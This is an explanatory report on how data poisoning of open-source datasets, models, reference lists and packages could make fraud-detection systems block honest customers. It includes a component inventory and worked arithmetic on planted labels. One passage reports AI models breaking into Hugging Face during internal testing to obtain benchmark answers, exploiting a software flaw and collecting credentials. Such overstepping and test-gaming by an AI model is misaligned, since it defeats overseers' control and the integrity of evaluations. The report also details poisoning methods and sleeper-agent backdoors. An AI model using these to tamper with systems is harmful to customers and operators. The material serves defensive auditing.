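# Data poisoning of open-source components in production fraud-detection systems

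## How a fraud-detection system comes to block a customer

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a machine-learning model learns from, or a reference list it consults, to make its decisions go wrong. Banks, payment companies and online shops use such models to decide which payments to stop and which accounts to freeze. They build them partly from open-source components: datasets, pretrained models, reference lists and software packages that outsiders made and published. Tampering with a component can let fraud through. It can also cause a lockout, in which the system treats honest people as criminals and they lose access to a card or an account. No lockout caused by poisoning at a named financial firm has become public, but lockouts with innocent causes happen every day, and poisoning would act through the same systems.

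### One payment from checkout to decision

Suppose a customer of a fictional payment company, travelling abroad with a new phone, orders a coat for €180. The shop sends the company the amount, the card details and some technical data about the phone and its connection. Software turns these into features, the numbers and categories that the model takes as input. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a card-fraud system at a European retail bank that uses 87 features, though the paper calls the system "representative", so it may be a composite. Some features record the payment itself, such as the amount and the type of merchant. Others record the distance from the cardholder's home region, whether the device is familiar, and how often and how much the card has spent in the past hour, day and week compared with the cardholder's habits. Larger systems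 use more features. Radar, the fraud product of the American payment company Stripe, assesses over 1,000 characteristics of each payment, according to *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023.

The model combines the features into one score. The foreign location and the unknown phone raise the score for the coat purchase, while years of regular card use lower it.

People also write rules by hand that work alongside the model. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives examples that block cards issued outside the merchant's country, allow all payments from the merchant's own call centre, and send prepaid-card payments above 1,000 dollars to a reviewer. Another asks every new customer for 3D Secure, a check in which cardholders confirm the payment with their own bank. A blocking rule can stop the coat purchase whatever its score, so anyone investigating a wrongful block first has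 to find out whether the model was responsible.

The system turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. Many systems use two. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) lets a payment with risk score R through if R < θ₁, sends it to review if θ₁ ≤ R < θ₂, and rejects it if R ≥ θ₂, with each institution setting its own θ₁ and θ₂. Stripe's Radar scores payments from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the default thresholds are 65 for elevated risk and 75 for high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments but allows elevated-risk ones unless the merchant has chosen otherwise, so a single point can determine whether a payment is blocked.

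A block stops one purchase, while a freeze stops all activity on the account, including incoming wages and rent payments. Companies usually reserve freezes for a very high score, a run of suspicious payments or a match on a list.

This happens too fast for a person to intervene. The bank system that Mestre and colleagues describe has 200 milliseconds for the whole process, and analysts can override a block only afterwards. Bank transfers allow a little more time, since EU law gives euro-area providers ten seconds to complete an instant payment (*KONTOGRAPH*, 2026). In *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, the economists Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) argue that banks should slow down risky payments to give people time to judge them. Without such a delay, an error in the score affects the customer before anyone can review it.

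### How the model learns

The model is trained on past payments, each labeled "fraud" or "genuine". Training adjusts the model until it gives high scores mostly to payments labeled "fraud".

The most common type of model is the gradient-boosted decision tree. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the phone new? is the amount above €150?) that ends in a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier trees together still make. The model adds up the trees' numbers and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of fraud. The bank system above has 250 trees, each at most six questions deep.

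*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing boosted trees: they are accurate on data in rows and columns, they return a score quickly, and they capture interactions between features, such as a new phone that matters only when the payment also comes from abroad. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data, found that the trees are still competitive, but that deep neural networks match them when given more computing time and used in combination. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) states that boosted trees dominate this kind of classification, which is a little strong by now.

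Some large payment companies have already moved away from boosted trees. Stripe removed XGBoost, the best-known open-source package for them, from Radar in mid-2022 and cut training time by over 85%, to less than two hours. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the payments group Ant International, compared an XGBoost system with a neural network pretrained on unlabelled payment histories. In a live trial on randomly assigned traffic, the network's chargeback rate was 37.7% lower. Both companies were reporting on their own products, but the trend is clear enough that an auditor in late 2026 should expect to find both boosted trees and neural networks.

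Fraudsters change their methods, so companies retrain both kinds on fresh labels, in some cases daily. Each retraining is another chance for bad data to get in.

### Labels arrive late, and some never arrive

Nobody knows whether a payment is fraudulent when it is made. The label comes later, when the cardholder notices a strange purchase and reports it or disputes it through the bank. In a dispute, the bank then takes the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. Han and colleagues measured the delay for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud reports received by late October, 65.5% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85.7% within 60 days and 98.3% within 120 days.

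Card issuers can learn sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that a real system blocked 30% of cards within a day of their first fraud, and a large majority within a week to ten days. The two measurements concern different events, and a company's delay depends on its place in the payment chain. Regulated firms add a further delay because they test and approve any software change before release. Counting both delays, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the time between noticing a possible problem and confirming it at six months or longer in some cases.

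A genuine payment that the model blocks never produces a chargeback, as missed fraud eventually does, because no money moved and there is nothing to dispute. The company cannot count on a complaint either. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) says that many cardholders just use another card. The ordinary training data therefore lacks the errors that lock customers out.

Companies have to take deliberate steps to detect genuine payments that their systems block by mistake. For eight weeks in the summer of 2026, Ant's three competing models scored payments from small and medium-sized merchants without intervening, so that Ant could observe the true outcomes. Stripe alters the reported risk score on a small subset of payments, partly to measure how often Radar, its fraud-detection system, is wrong about genuine ones.

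The labels that do arrive contain mistakes too. Some customers dispute purchases that they made themselves, which the industry calls first-party misuse. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of 1,278 merchant professionals, respondents believed that 17% of their fraud disputes were first-party misuse. That figure may be too high, because two Visa businesses that sell fraud tools co-sponsored the survey and merchants have a reason to blame the customer. But even if the true share were half that, fraud models would routinely be trained on genuine payments labelled as fraud, without any attack.

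### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning is deliberate by definition, so a wrong label caused by a forgetful customer is noise, but the same label is poison if someone plants it to change what the model learns.

Evasion is also deliberate, but the fraudster shapes a payment to avoid being flagged and doesn't alter the model. Han and colleagues describe a case in Ant's data in which a fraudster was refused, tried a new card on the same phone, was refused again, and then succeeded with a new card and a new phone, two minutes after the first attempt. The line between evasion and poisoning is not always clear. Some fraudsters "warm" an account with weeks of ordinary-looking purchases before misusing it. This is evasion if they only want the account to look normal, but poisoning if they want those purchases to enter the training data and shift the model.

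Drift can happen without an adversary. As the world changes, the data the model learned from describes it less well, and the model's errors grow. Jagtiani and colleagues give the example of Zillow, a property company that trained its pricing models on years of rising house prices. When the market slowed in 2021, the models all erred in the same direction. A fraud model can drift in the same way and start blocking honest people, for example when a new kind of phone or a holiday destination suddenly becomes popular.

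Finally, software bugs can corrupt a feature without anyone tampering with the data. For example, a failed currency conversion can turn a 5,000-yen lunch into a 5,000-euro one. Bugs that crash the scoring altogether do not necessarily block customers. When Radar cannot evaluate a payment, Stripe marks the risk as unknown and, in its documented example, authorises the charge. A poisoned model raises no such error because it returns a valid but incorrect score.

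### Letting fraud in, or keeping customers out

An attacker can poison a fraud model so that it blocks honest customers, although most people who discuss poisoned fraud models assume the aim is to get stolen money through, which pays directly. Poisoning that blocks honest customers takes two forms. Availability poisoning is meant to make the whole system unusable by flagging genuine customers in large numbers. Targeted poisoning changes decisions only for chosen customers, payments or segments (groups that share a feature, such as a country, an email provider or a type of device). Thieves can also use targeted poisoning to get their own payments approved. Either form can work through a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern.

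*When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), sorts attacks on training data by whether the attacker alters the labels, the features, or the set of records, to which the attacker can add invented ones. According to the survey, a small change can do large damage in finance because the model's output triggers further automatic steps, such as blocking a transaction, with little human oversight, and the results of those steps feed into the next round of training.

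Who would want to lock out somebody else's customers? The motives below are plausible, not documented.

A competitor might poison a fraud-detection system's data to win over the customers it wrongly blocks. Datos Insights reports that a third of financial institutions have lost between 2% and 5% of their customers, apparently over failed payments. But a public dataset or list has many users, quite possibly including the competitor, so only narrowly targeted poisoning would make commercial sense. An extortionist has less reason to worry about affecting other users, but needs a credible way to switch the damage on and off, which a backdoor provides and general corruption of the data does not. For a saboteur, such as an angry insider or a hostile state, availability poisoning would be enough, because a saboteur needs neither profit nor precision.

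The last candidates are the fraudsters themselves, who would benefit later. If a control blocks enough good customers, managers will raise the threshold or switch the control off, and real fraud then passes. The plan depends on managers reacting, and they may be slow to do so. In FICO's *Fraud in the Age of AI*, a survey of 202 fraud professionals, reducing friction for customers came last among investment priorities.

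### A million payments a day

Some arithmetic helps show how much harm an extra false positive does and how hard it is to notice. Suppose the fictional company handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent and 999,000 are genuine. The model catches 80% of the frauds, or 800. It also wrongly flags 0.2% of genuine payments, which is its false-positive rate. The company blocks every payment the model flags, so it wrongly blocks 0.002 × 999,000 = 1,998 payments a day.

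Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are fraud:

precision = frauds caught ÷ (frauds caught + genuine payments flagged) = 800 ÷ 2,798 ≈ 29%.

About seven in ten blocks affect honest customers, although the model is wrong about only one genuine payment in 500. Genuine payments outnumber frauds 999 to 1, so even this low error rate produces more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

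Now let the false-positive rate rise to 1%, from poisoning or any other cause, and leave the rest alone.

| Per day | False-positive rate 0.2% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 800 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 200 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 1,998 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 28.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, falls by less than one percentage point while the number of people turned away grows fivefold. A model that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the working model. The share of fraud caught stays at 80% throughout, so neither is a good measure of the damage. The false-positive rate and precision do show it, but calculating them requires knowing which of the blocked payments were genuine.

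The fictional company's starting point is plausible. Stripe gives Radar's false-positive rate as 0.1%, with about one payment in 1,000 fraudulent. At those rates, even a model that caught every fraud would block about one legitimate payment for each fraudulent one. Mestre and colleagues' bank system has a lower false-positive rate, near 0.03%. It processes 4.2 million payments a day and catches 83% of fraud with a stated precision of 71%, which works out at about 1,140 wrongful flags a day.

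Figures from merchants are far higher. Signifyd, which sells fraud protection to online shops, uses data from Datos Insights to put the average share of orders wrongly declined at 1.51%. PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Say False Declines Cost Them Sales* reports that nearly half of merchants estimate they lose up to 5% of legitimate orders. In the survey by FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, a third of institutions called their false-positive rates high or very high, as did half of those in the Asia-Pacific region. In the Visa survey, more merchants reported higher rates than a year earlier. Datos Insights, which sells its research to the industry, estimates the worldwide cost of false declines in 2025 at $213 billion.

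These numbers are all approximate. Most come from companies with something to sell, their denominators differ (payments, orders, opinions), and the labels needed to check them mostly do not exist. They vary so widely that a company whose false-positive rate had jumped from 0.2% to 1% would still look ordinary beside the merchants' figures. To notice the problem, it would have to compare its rate with its own past rates.

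Some systems are designed to limit the damage. Ant's system intervenes on a fixed 0.5% of payments, those with the highest scores, instead of on every payment above a fixed threshold. At the fictional company, that would mean 5,000 interventions a day, however badly the model went wrong. If 800 of those caught frauds, the other 4,200 would fall on genuine payments. If poisoning halved the number of frauds caught to 400, interventions on genuine payments would rise only to 4,600. The cap prevents a mass lockout but does little to protect a targeted segment of customers, because their payments can fill the 5,000 places without changing the daily total.

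## Listing the open-source parts and the ways each can be tampered with

The easiest way to list a fraud system's components is to start from one blocked payment and work backwards. For the €180 coat, an auditor asks which rule or model stopped the purchase, which features raised the score, and where each feature's value came from. The card's country came from a table of card-number ranges that somebody downloaded. The warning about the customer's email address came from a public list of throwaway domains. The model came from a training run with its own data, labels and software. Purchasing records omit most of these parts because they were free.

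Engineers forget things, so the auditor should check their answers against the packages installed on the scoring servers, the download addresses in scheduled jobs, and the files that the training script opens. Packages also install other packages, so the full list is usually much longer than the one the engineers chose.

For each component, the inventory should record who can change it, how and how quickly a change would affect live decisions, and what trace it would leave. A bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components with their versions and origins) supplies the names, but the rest requires analysis. It also helps to note whether a component can run hostile code or only mislead the model, because the two dangers need different checks.

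### Hostile code and altered data

In a code compromise, an attacker plants instructions that run on the company's machines, for instance to steal passwords. In a data compromise, the attacker changes labels in a dataset, entries in a list or a model's weights (its learned numbers). The company's software then makes wrong decisions even though it works as designed and runs no malicious code.

Malware scanners look for hostile instructions, so they will pass a table of payments in which someone has switched 300 labels from "genuine" to "fraud". A checksum, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, helps only if the file was clean when its publisher computed the checksum. Filters built to find poison can also fail. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned language-model training data that can get past checks on the data. The checks it studied included word-frequency filters,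 language models acting as judges, and paraphrasing.

Code and data are not always separate. Some datasets come with a loading script, and some model formats can run instructions when a program opens the file. Scanners for such files also raise false alarms. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) examines reports that scanners had flagged several image models as malicious, and traces the alarms to one ordinary Python function. A code compromise can also lead to data poisoning, because an attacker who uses malicious code to steal a database password can then alter the labels in the database.

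### Public and synthetic training data

Real payment records are confidential, so researchers rely on a few public datasets. The best known comes from the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB) and holds 284,807 card payments, of which 492 are frauds. *ERP-RiskBench* uses it as a test of extreme imbalance. To protect the cardholders, the dataset's publishers replaced most of the original features with unnamed numerical combinations, so a company cannot match its own payments to the dataset's columns.

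The IEEE-CIS dataset, from a 2019 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, is larger and more detailed, with 590,540 transactions and 432 features. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) uses it as a stand-in for production data. Its fraud rate is 3.5%, 35 times that of the fictional company, so a model trained on it without correction would greatly overestimate how often fraud occurs.

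PaySim, a program that simulates the customers of a mobile-money service, was written because real data was scarce. Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, generated the Bank Account Fraud dataset from eight months of account applications to a large consumer bank. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of the applications were fraudulent, depending on the month. *Turning the Tables* (2022) explains that the bank rejects an application that the model flags, so a false positive keeps an honest person from getting an account. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) describes the dataset as a stress test for accuracy and fairness.

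All four are known as research benchmarks, and none has a publicly documented role in a live fraud system. Any influence on live decisions is probably indirect. An engineer might use IEEE-CIS to choose between two model designs, or PaySim to test a new rule. A supplier might train a demonstration model on public data, and a hurried client might keep it. An auditor has to ask about such uses because they would not appear in the production model's list of training data.

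Anyone who controls the hosting account can replace one of these files, and anyone at all can post an altered copy elsewhere under the same name. PaySim's maintainers could affect every simulation run on a new version by changing one line of its code. A change has no effect until someone downloads the altered version, which may take years, and builds on it. If the company kept its old copy, the change is easy to trace because an investigator can compare the two files line by line.

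### Split-view and frontrunning poisoning

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this.

In split-view poisoning, people who download a dataset's images receive a different picture from the one its compilers saw at the same address. This can happen when a website's domain name expires and somebody else buys it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures, and counted the visitors. In six months they logged over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

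They also simulated an attack locally. By altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. By altering another 1,000, they made a safety filter falsely flag a chosen image as unsafe in over 90% of attempts.

Frontrunning poisoning works against datasets that copy a website on a known schedule. Wikipedia's volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before a regular snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Without editing any articles, Carlini and colleagues estimated from past snapshots and edit histories that an attacker could have slipped changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They expected the real figure to be lower because suspicious editors would be blocked.

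They searched two of the image datasets for signs of split-view poisoning and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began publishing checksums of their images, and the most popular download tool added an option to verify them. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals, presumably mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded their pictures. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million images still online. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no checksums. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on backdoors, still recommended that organisations vet their sources and track provenance.

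The fraud datasets above are ordinary files, so split-view poisoning does not threaten them. It matters more for identity checks. The way companies copy reference lists also allows an attack similar to frontrunning.

### Pretrained models

A pretrained model is one that someone else has trained, which a company uses as is or trains a little further. For payments, the open candidates are tabular models such as TabPFN, which makes predictions from rows and columns of data. Companies have published little about using them in live fraud decisions, and the pretrained network that Ant tested was its own.

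Open models are better suited to identity checks. When a customer opens or recovers an account, one image model may read the passport and another compare its photograph with a selfie, and an error by either can keep the customer out. Suppliers of these checks seldom disclose which open models or face collections they started from. Three of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined were collections of celebrity faces, and these had the largest shares of images on expired domains, between 3.7% and 6.5%. Two of the three came with checksums, but for each of those two, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them.

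Anyone who holds or steals the password to a publisher's account on a model-sharing site can replace the model's weights. A company whose servers fetch the latest version at start-up will run the new weights after the next restart, while a company that loads its own saved copy will run them only if someone decides to update. Sharing sites usually keep a dated history, so an investigator can find out when the weights changed. Working out what the change does is much harder, because legitimate retraining also alters millions of numbers.

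Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes planting a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Advanced agents can detect such an edit, and Microsoft has not seen one in real attacks, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead coding agents to run hostile code. Neither the Microsoft piece nor *Trained to betray* concerns fraud classifiers, but a fraud team that lets a coding agent write its software should include the agent in its inventory.

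### Reference lists

Tampering with a reference list is the quickest way to affect customers, because no model has to be trained first. The company's software looks up an email domain, an IP address or the first digits of a card number in the list and puts the result directly into a rule or a feature. If a tampered card-range table lists a domestic bank's cards as foreign, a merchant that blocks foreign cards will refuse that bank's customers as soon as the new table loads. The fraud model may also raise their scores, because it learned from correct data that foreign cards are riskier.

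Volunteers maintain many of the free lists of disposable email domains and card ranges. Anyone can propose a change, and one or two maintainers accept it. Lists of suspicious internet addresses depend on reports and observed behaviour, so an outsider can influence them without access to them. Mobile operators also often put large numbers of customers behind a single address.

Researchers have studied lists of phishing websites more closely. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) collected 2.3 million phishing links from seven lists, including PhishTank, OpenPhish and the database of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association whose members include banks. Their membership does not show that any bank uses the database to block payments.

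One protection is to act only when several sources agree. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) counted a domain as malicious if at least five scanning engines had flagged it, a threshold it describes as common practice in research and industry. An attacker then has to mislead five engines, or fewer if some copy from the others.

Blocklists also become inaccurate with age. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) rechecked 50 randomly chosen websites from collections of scam text messages and found that nearly all were now harmless. An auditor who finds a harmless domain on a blocklist therefore cannot conclude that someone planted it.

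Most companies copy public lists on a schedule, which makes frontrunning possible. If the copy runs at 2:00 every morning, a false entry that appears at 1:50 and disappears at 2:30 stays in force for a day. If the company also stores the lookup result with each payment, the false warning stays in the training data for much longer. Lists kept in a public code repository have a full change history, but for other lists the only record of the entry may be the company's own saved copies.

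### Software packages

Packages have the best-documented production use of any open-source component. Stripe, for example, previously used XGBoost. A package can be changed by its maintainers, by anyone who obtains their publishing credentials, or by anyone who controls a package it depends on. Users get the changed version the next time they install the package, sometimes within minutes. Four attacks between 2022 and 2026 illustrate this.

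An attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, in December 2022. PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, distributed a component with the same name from its own site, but the standard installer gave PyPI's copy precedence. People who installed PyTorch's experimental nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package. According to PyTorch, it sent out system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The stable releases were unaffected, and PyTorch reported no altered training data or models.

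Ultralytics, a package for recognising objects in images, had four malicious releases between 4 and 7 December 2024. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* reports that the first was available for about 12 hours and the second for one hour. The releases installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. Google then banned some users of Colab, its service for running code on Google's computers, for suspected abuse, presumably because the miner was running under their names. The attack worked by running hostile code rather than by misleading a model. Schulz and colleagues found edits to the package's code but no sign of a malicious model file.

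OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the public advisory on this attack, notes that the mining code was in the packaged files but not in the project's public source code, so reading the source would not have revealed it. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how investigators used signed publishing records to trace the first two compromised releases to the project's own automated build. The last two had no such records and matched no activity in the source code, which pointed to a stolen publishing token.

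On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many language models through one interface. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its own software. The malicious versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads and puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI holds the upload records. If the exposure lasted that long, a company that installed the newest packages once a day at a random time would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of installing a malicious version.

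PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version available. The attack did not affect users of the project's official Docker image, which fixes the version of every package. Neither account mentions altered training data or models, but a thief could have used a stolen database password to alter both later.

An intruder broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets, by uploading a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the site's processing software to run code on one of its machines. Over a weekend in July 2026, the intruder collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. The intruder reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

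OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruder was a group of its own AI models, which had broken in during internal testing to find the answers to a benchmark. To reach the internet, the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that companies place between their developers and public package stores. Programs of this kind therefore belong on the inventory too. Crosman (2026) reported in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* that banks were not directly affected, but an intruder with the same access would have been well placed to attempt poisoning.

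### Labelling and data-generation tools

Fraud labels come from disputes and from analysts, who record their verdicts in case-review software. That software may be open source, and it may suggest a label that a tired analyst accepts. Anyone who can log in can mark genuine payments as fraud, and the labels take effect at the next retraining. The most useful record for tracing this tampering is a log of who set each label and when.

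Outsiders can sometimes influence labels without logging in. Developers of malware detectors often let antivirus programs label their training files. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that exploits differences in how antivirus programs and the detector separate safe files from malicious ones. When 13 antivirus programs supplied the labels, the attack succeeded on 92% of the chosen files after retraining, and six existing defences gave only limited protection. A payment company that takes labels from an outside scoring service could have a similar weakness, though nobody seems to have tested this.

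Data-generation tools create synthetic fraud examples because real ones are scarce. SMOTE creates new examples that lie between existing ones, and CTGAN trains a neural network to imitate the real records. *Synthetic Data Applications in Finance* (2024) applied both to a public credit-card dataset. Researchers often use these tools, but companies rarely disclose whether their live models depend on them.

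Such a tool can multiply the effect of a poisoned record. The ULB dataset has 284,315 genuine payments and 492 frauds. Balancing the two groups only by adding frauds would require about 578 rows for each real fraud (284,315 ÷ 492), so a single planted record could influence hundreds of rows. Most teams also discard some genuine payments, which reduces the number of rows needed per fraud.

Generators also distort data when nobody has tampered with them. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) tested them on timing, bursts of activity and links between accounts, and found that they did not reproduce these patterns faithfully. Odd patterns in generated data are therefore weak evidence of an attack. A company can investigate them only if it saved the generated rows along with the tool's version and settings, and many teams delete the rows once training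 ends.

### The fictional company's inventory

The table lists invented components for the fictional company, which retrains its model every night. The components whose tampering could affect customers soonest come first.

| Component and use | Who can change it | Route to a live decision | Shortest delay | Trace | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-address reputation list, used as a feature | List operator; outsiders who file reports or misuse an address | Hourly refresh changes scores | 1 hour | Only the company's saved copies | Data |
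| Open image model that reads passports | Holder of the publisher's account; the identity-check supplier | Servers load the latest weights when they restart | Hours | Version history; changed checksum | Data; also code in some file formats |
| Disposable email domains, used in a blocking rule | Volunteers propose changes; two maintainers accept them | Nightly copy | Minutes to 1 day | Public change history; saved copies | Data |
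| XGBoost and 140 other packages | Maintainers; anyone with their credentials | Nightly rebuild of the training and scoring software | Minutes to 1 day | Build logs; package-store records | Code |
| Case-review software, used for labels | Its maintainers; any analyst or intruder with a login | Wrong labels enter the nightly retraining | 1 day | Log of who set each label | Both |
| SMOTE tool, used to add fraud examples | Its maintainers; anyone who can plant a fraud label | Generated rows enter the nightly retraining | 1 day | None, because the company deletes the rows | Both |
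| Card-number ranges, used in country rules | Volunteer maintainers | Weekly copy | Minutes to 1 week | Public change history | Data |
| PaySim, used to try out new rules | Its maintainers | A badly tuned rule passes its test and goes live | Weeks | Code history; shifted test results | Both |
| IEEE-CIS dataset, used to choose model settings | Holder of the uploading account; anyone who posts a copy | Poor settings enter the next redesign | Months | Differences from the saved file | Data |

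## Working out how poisoned data turns into blocked customers

The fictional company's inventory lists the places where tampering could affect its decisions. The number of honest customers each kind of tampering would block depends on how the model turns training rows into scores. For simple models, an auditor can work out that number on paper.

### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Researchers describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker picks a limited number of training rows to do as much harm as possible, knowing that the defender will then fit the model to all the rows, including the planted ones. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write this out for a model that gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum to a probability.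 In slightly simplified notation:

maximise over x₁, …, x_q: L(D, β̂)

where β̂ is the β that minimises L(D ∪ P, β) + λ‖β‖²

- D is the clean training set.
- P is the set of q planted rows. The attacker chooses the features x₁ to x_q, while the labels are fixed in advance.
- D ∪ P is both sets together, which is what the defender trains on.
- β is the list of weights, and β̂ (beta-hat) is the list that training arrives at.
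- L is the loss. Each row adds −log of the probability that the model gave to the row's label. A genuine payment with a fraud score of 1% adds 0.01, and one with a score of 90% adds 2.30.
- λ‖β‖² is a penalty on large weights: the sum of their squares, times a positive number λ.

The first line is the attacker's problem and the second is the defender's. The attacker counts the loss only on clean rows, because those represent real payments. That loss includes both missed frauds and wrongful blocks, so an attacker who wanted to lock customers out would count only genuine payments, perhaps only those in one segment. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) defines such an attack with the added aim of reducing accuracy outside the segment as little as possible.

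Retraining the model for every conceivable set of planted rows would take forever. The penalty offers a way round this, because it gives the defender's problem exactly one solution. At that solution the following equation holds, with a label of 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine:

sum over all rows of (score − label) × features + 2λβ = 0

Moreira Costa and colleagues replace the training run with this equation, which leaves a single problem for software to solve. The equation also helps explain why false fraud labels are so powerful. Each row pulls on the weights in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. A genuine payment with a score of 0.1% has a gap of 0.001. If somebody labels it "fraud", the gap becomes 0.999 in the other direction, so at first it pulls as hard as 999 such payments labelled correctly.

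Finding a damaging attack this way now takes little computing time. The researchers used eight small public datasets, none of them about fraud. On seven, a laptop processor needed less than a second on average to choose the planted rows, and on the eighth, a collection of emails, it needed between 8 and 68 seconds. The attacks noticeably reduced accuracy on most of the datasets. Proving that no worse attack exists is much harder, and none of 128 one-hour runs managed it, though they did produce upper limits. With the paper's new formulation, the worst possible attack could raise the loss by at most 4% to 78% more than the best attack found, depending on the dataset and the number of planted rows. Tighter limits would let a defender state the most damage a given number of planted rows could do.

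The method needs a model whose loss changes smoothly with its weights. Boosted trees don't meet this requirement because they are built from yes-or-no splits. The method also assumes a strong attacker, who knows the clean training data and adds poisoned rows equal to 5% to 20% of its size. At the fictional company, 5% would be 500,000 rows. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) assumes a weaker attacker, who can only add rows and has never seen the training data, but has a separate sample of similar data.

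### Four hundred rows

The fictional company trains on 10,000,000 rows, of which 10,000 are frauds. One segment, say the customers of a small email provider, has 20,000 genuine rows and 20 frauds. An attacker adds 400 rows to this segment, all labelled "fraud". They make up 0.004% of the data.

The effect is easiest to follow in naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. It works with odds, meaning frauds divided by genuine payments. It starts from the odds for all payments and multiplies them by one ratio per feature, which compares how common the feature's value is among frauds and among genuine payments. For the segment, the starting odds and the first ratio are:

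(10,000 ÷ 9,990,000) × (20 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (20,000 ÷ 9,990,000) = 20 ÷ 20,000

The company-wide totals cancel, so only the segment's own counts remain. The rest takes five steps.

1. Before the attack, the segment's odds of fraud are 20 ÷ 20,000 = 0.001.
2. After the attack, they are 420 ÷ 20,000 = 0.021.
3. The odds of every payment in the segment have therefore risen by a factor of 0.021 ÷ 0.001 = 21.
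4. The company blocks payments that score 50% or more, which means odds of at least 1. A payment now reaches odds of 1 if its old odds were 1/21. That corresponds to an old score of (1/21) ÷ (1 + 1/21) = 1/22, or about 4.5%.
5. Suppose that 2% of the segment's genuine payments used to score above 4.5%, including the 0.2% that the model already blocked. The segment's false-positive rate rises from 0.2% to 2%.

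The calculation assumes that the planted rows have the same mix of other features as real frauds, so the evidence from those features doesn't change. The 2% is invented, but a company can get its own figure from its past scores. Naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence more than once, which makes its scores too extreme, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that half of such payments are frauds. The factor of 21 still applies to these scores.

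The segment makes about 2,000 genuine payments a day, so wrongful blocks there rise from 4 a day to 40. Across the company they rise from 1,998 to 2,034, which moves the overall false-positive rate from 0.200% to 0.204%, a change nobody would notice on a company-wide chart.

A small number of rows can do this because fraud is rare. If a segment has f real frauds and the attacker adds m false ones, the odds of fraud rise by a factor of 1 + m/f, which here is 1 + 400/20 = 21. If the attacker had labelled the 400 rows "genuine" instead, the odds would have gone from 20 ÷ 20,000 to 20 ÷ 20,400, a fall of 2%. Balancing the data by copying or synthesising frauds doesn't help, because it multiplies the real and false frauds alike.

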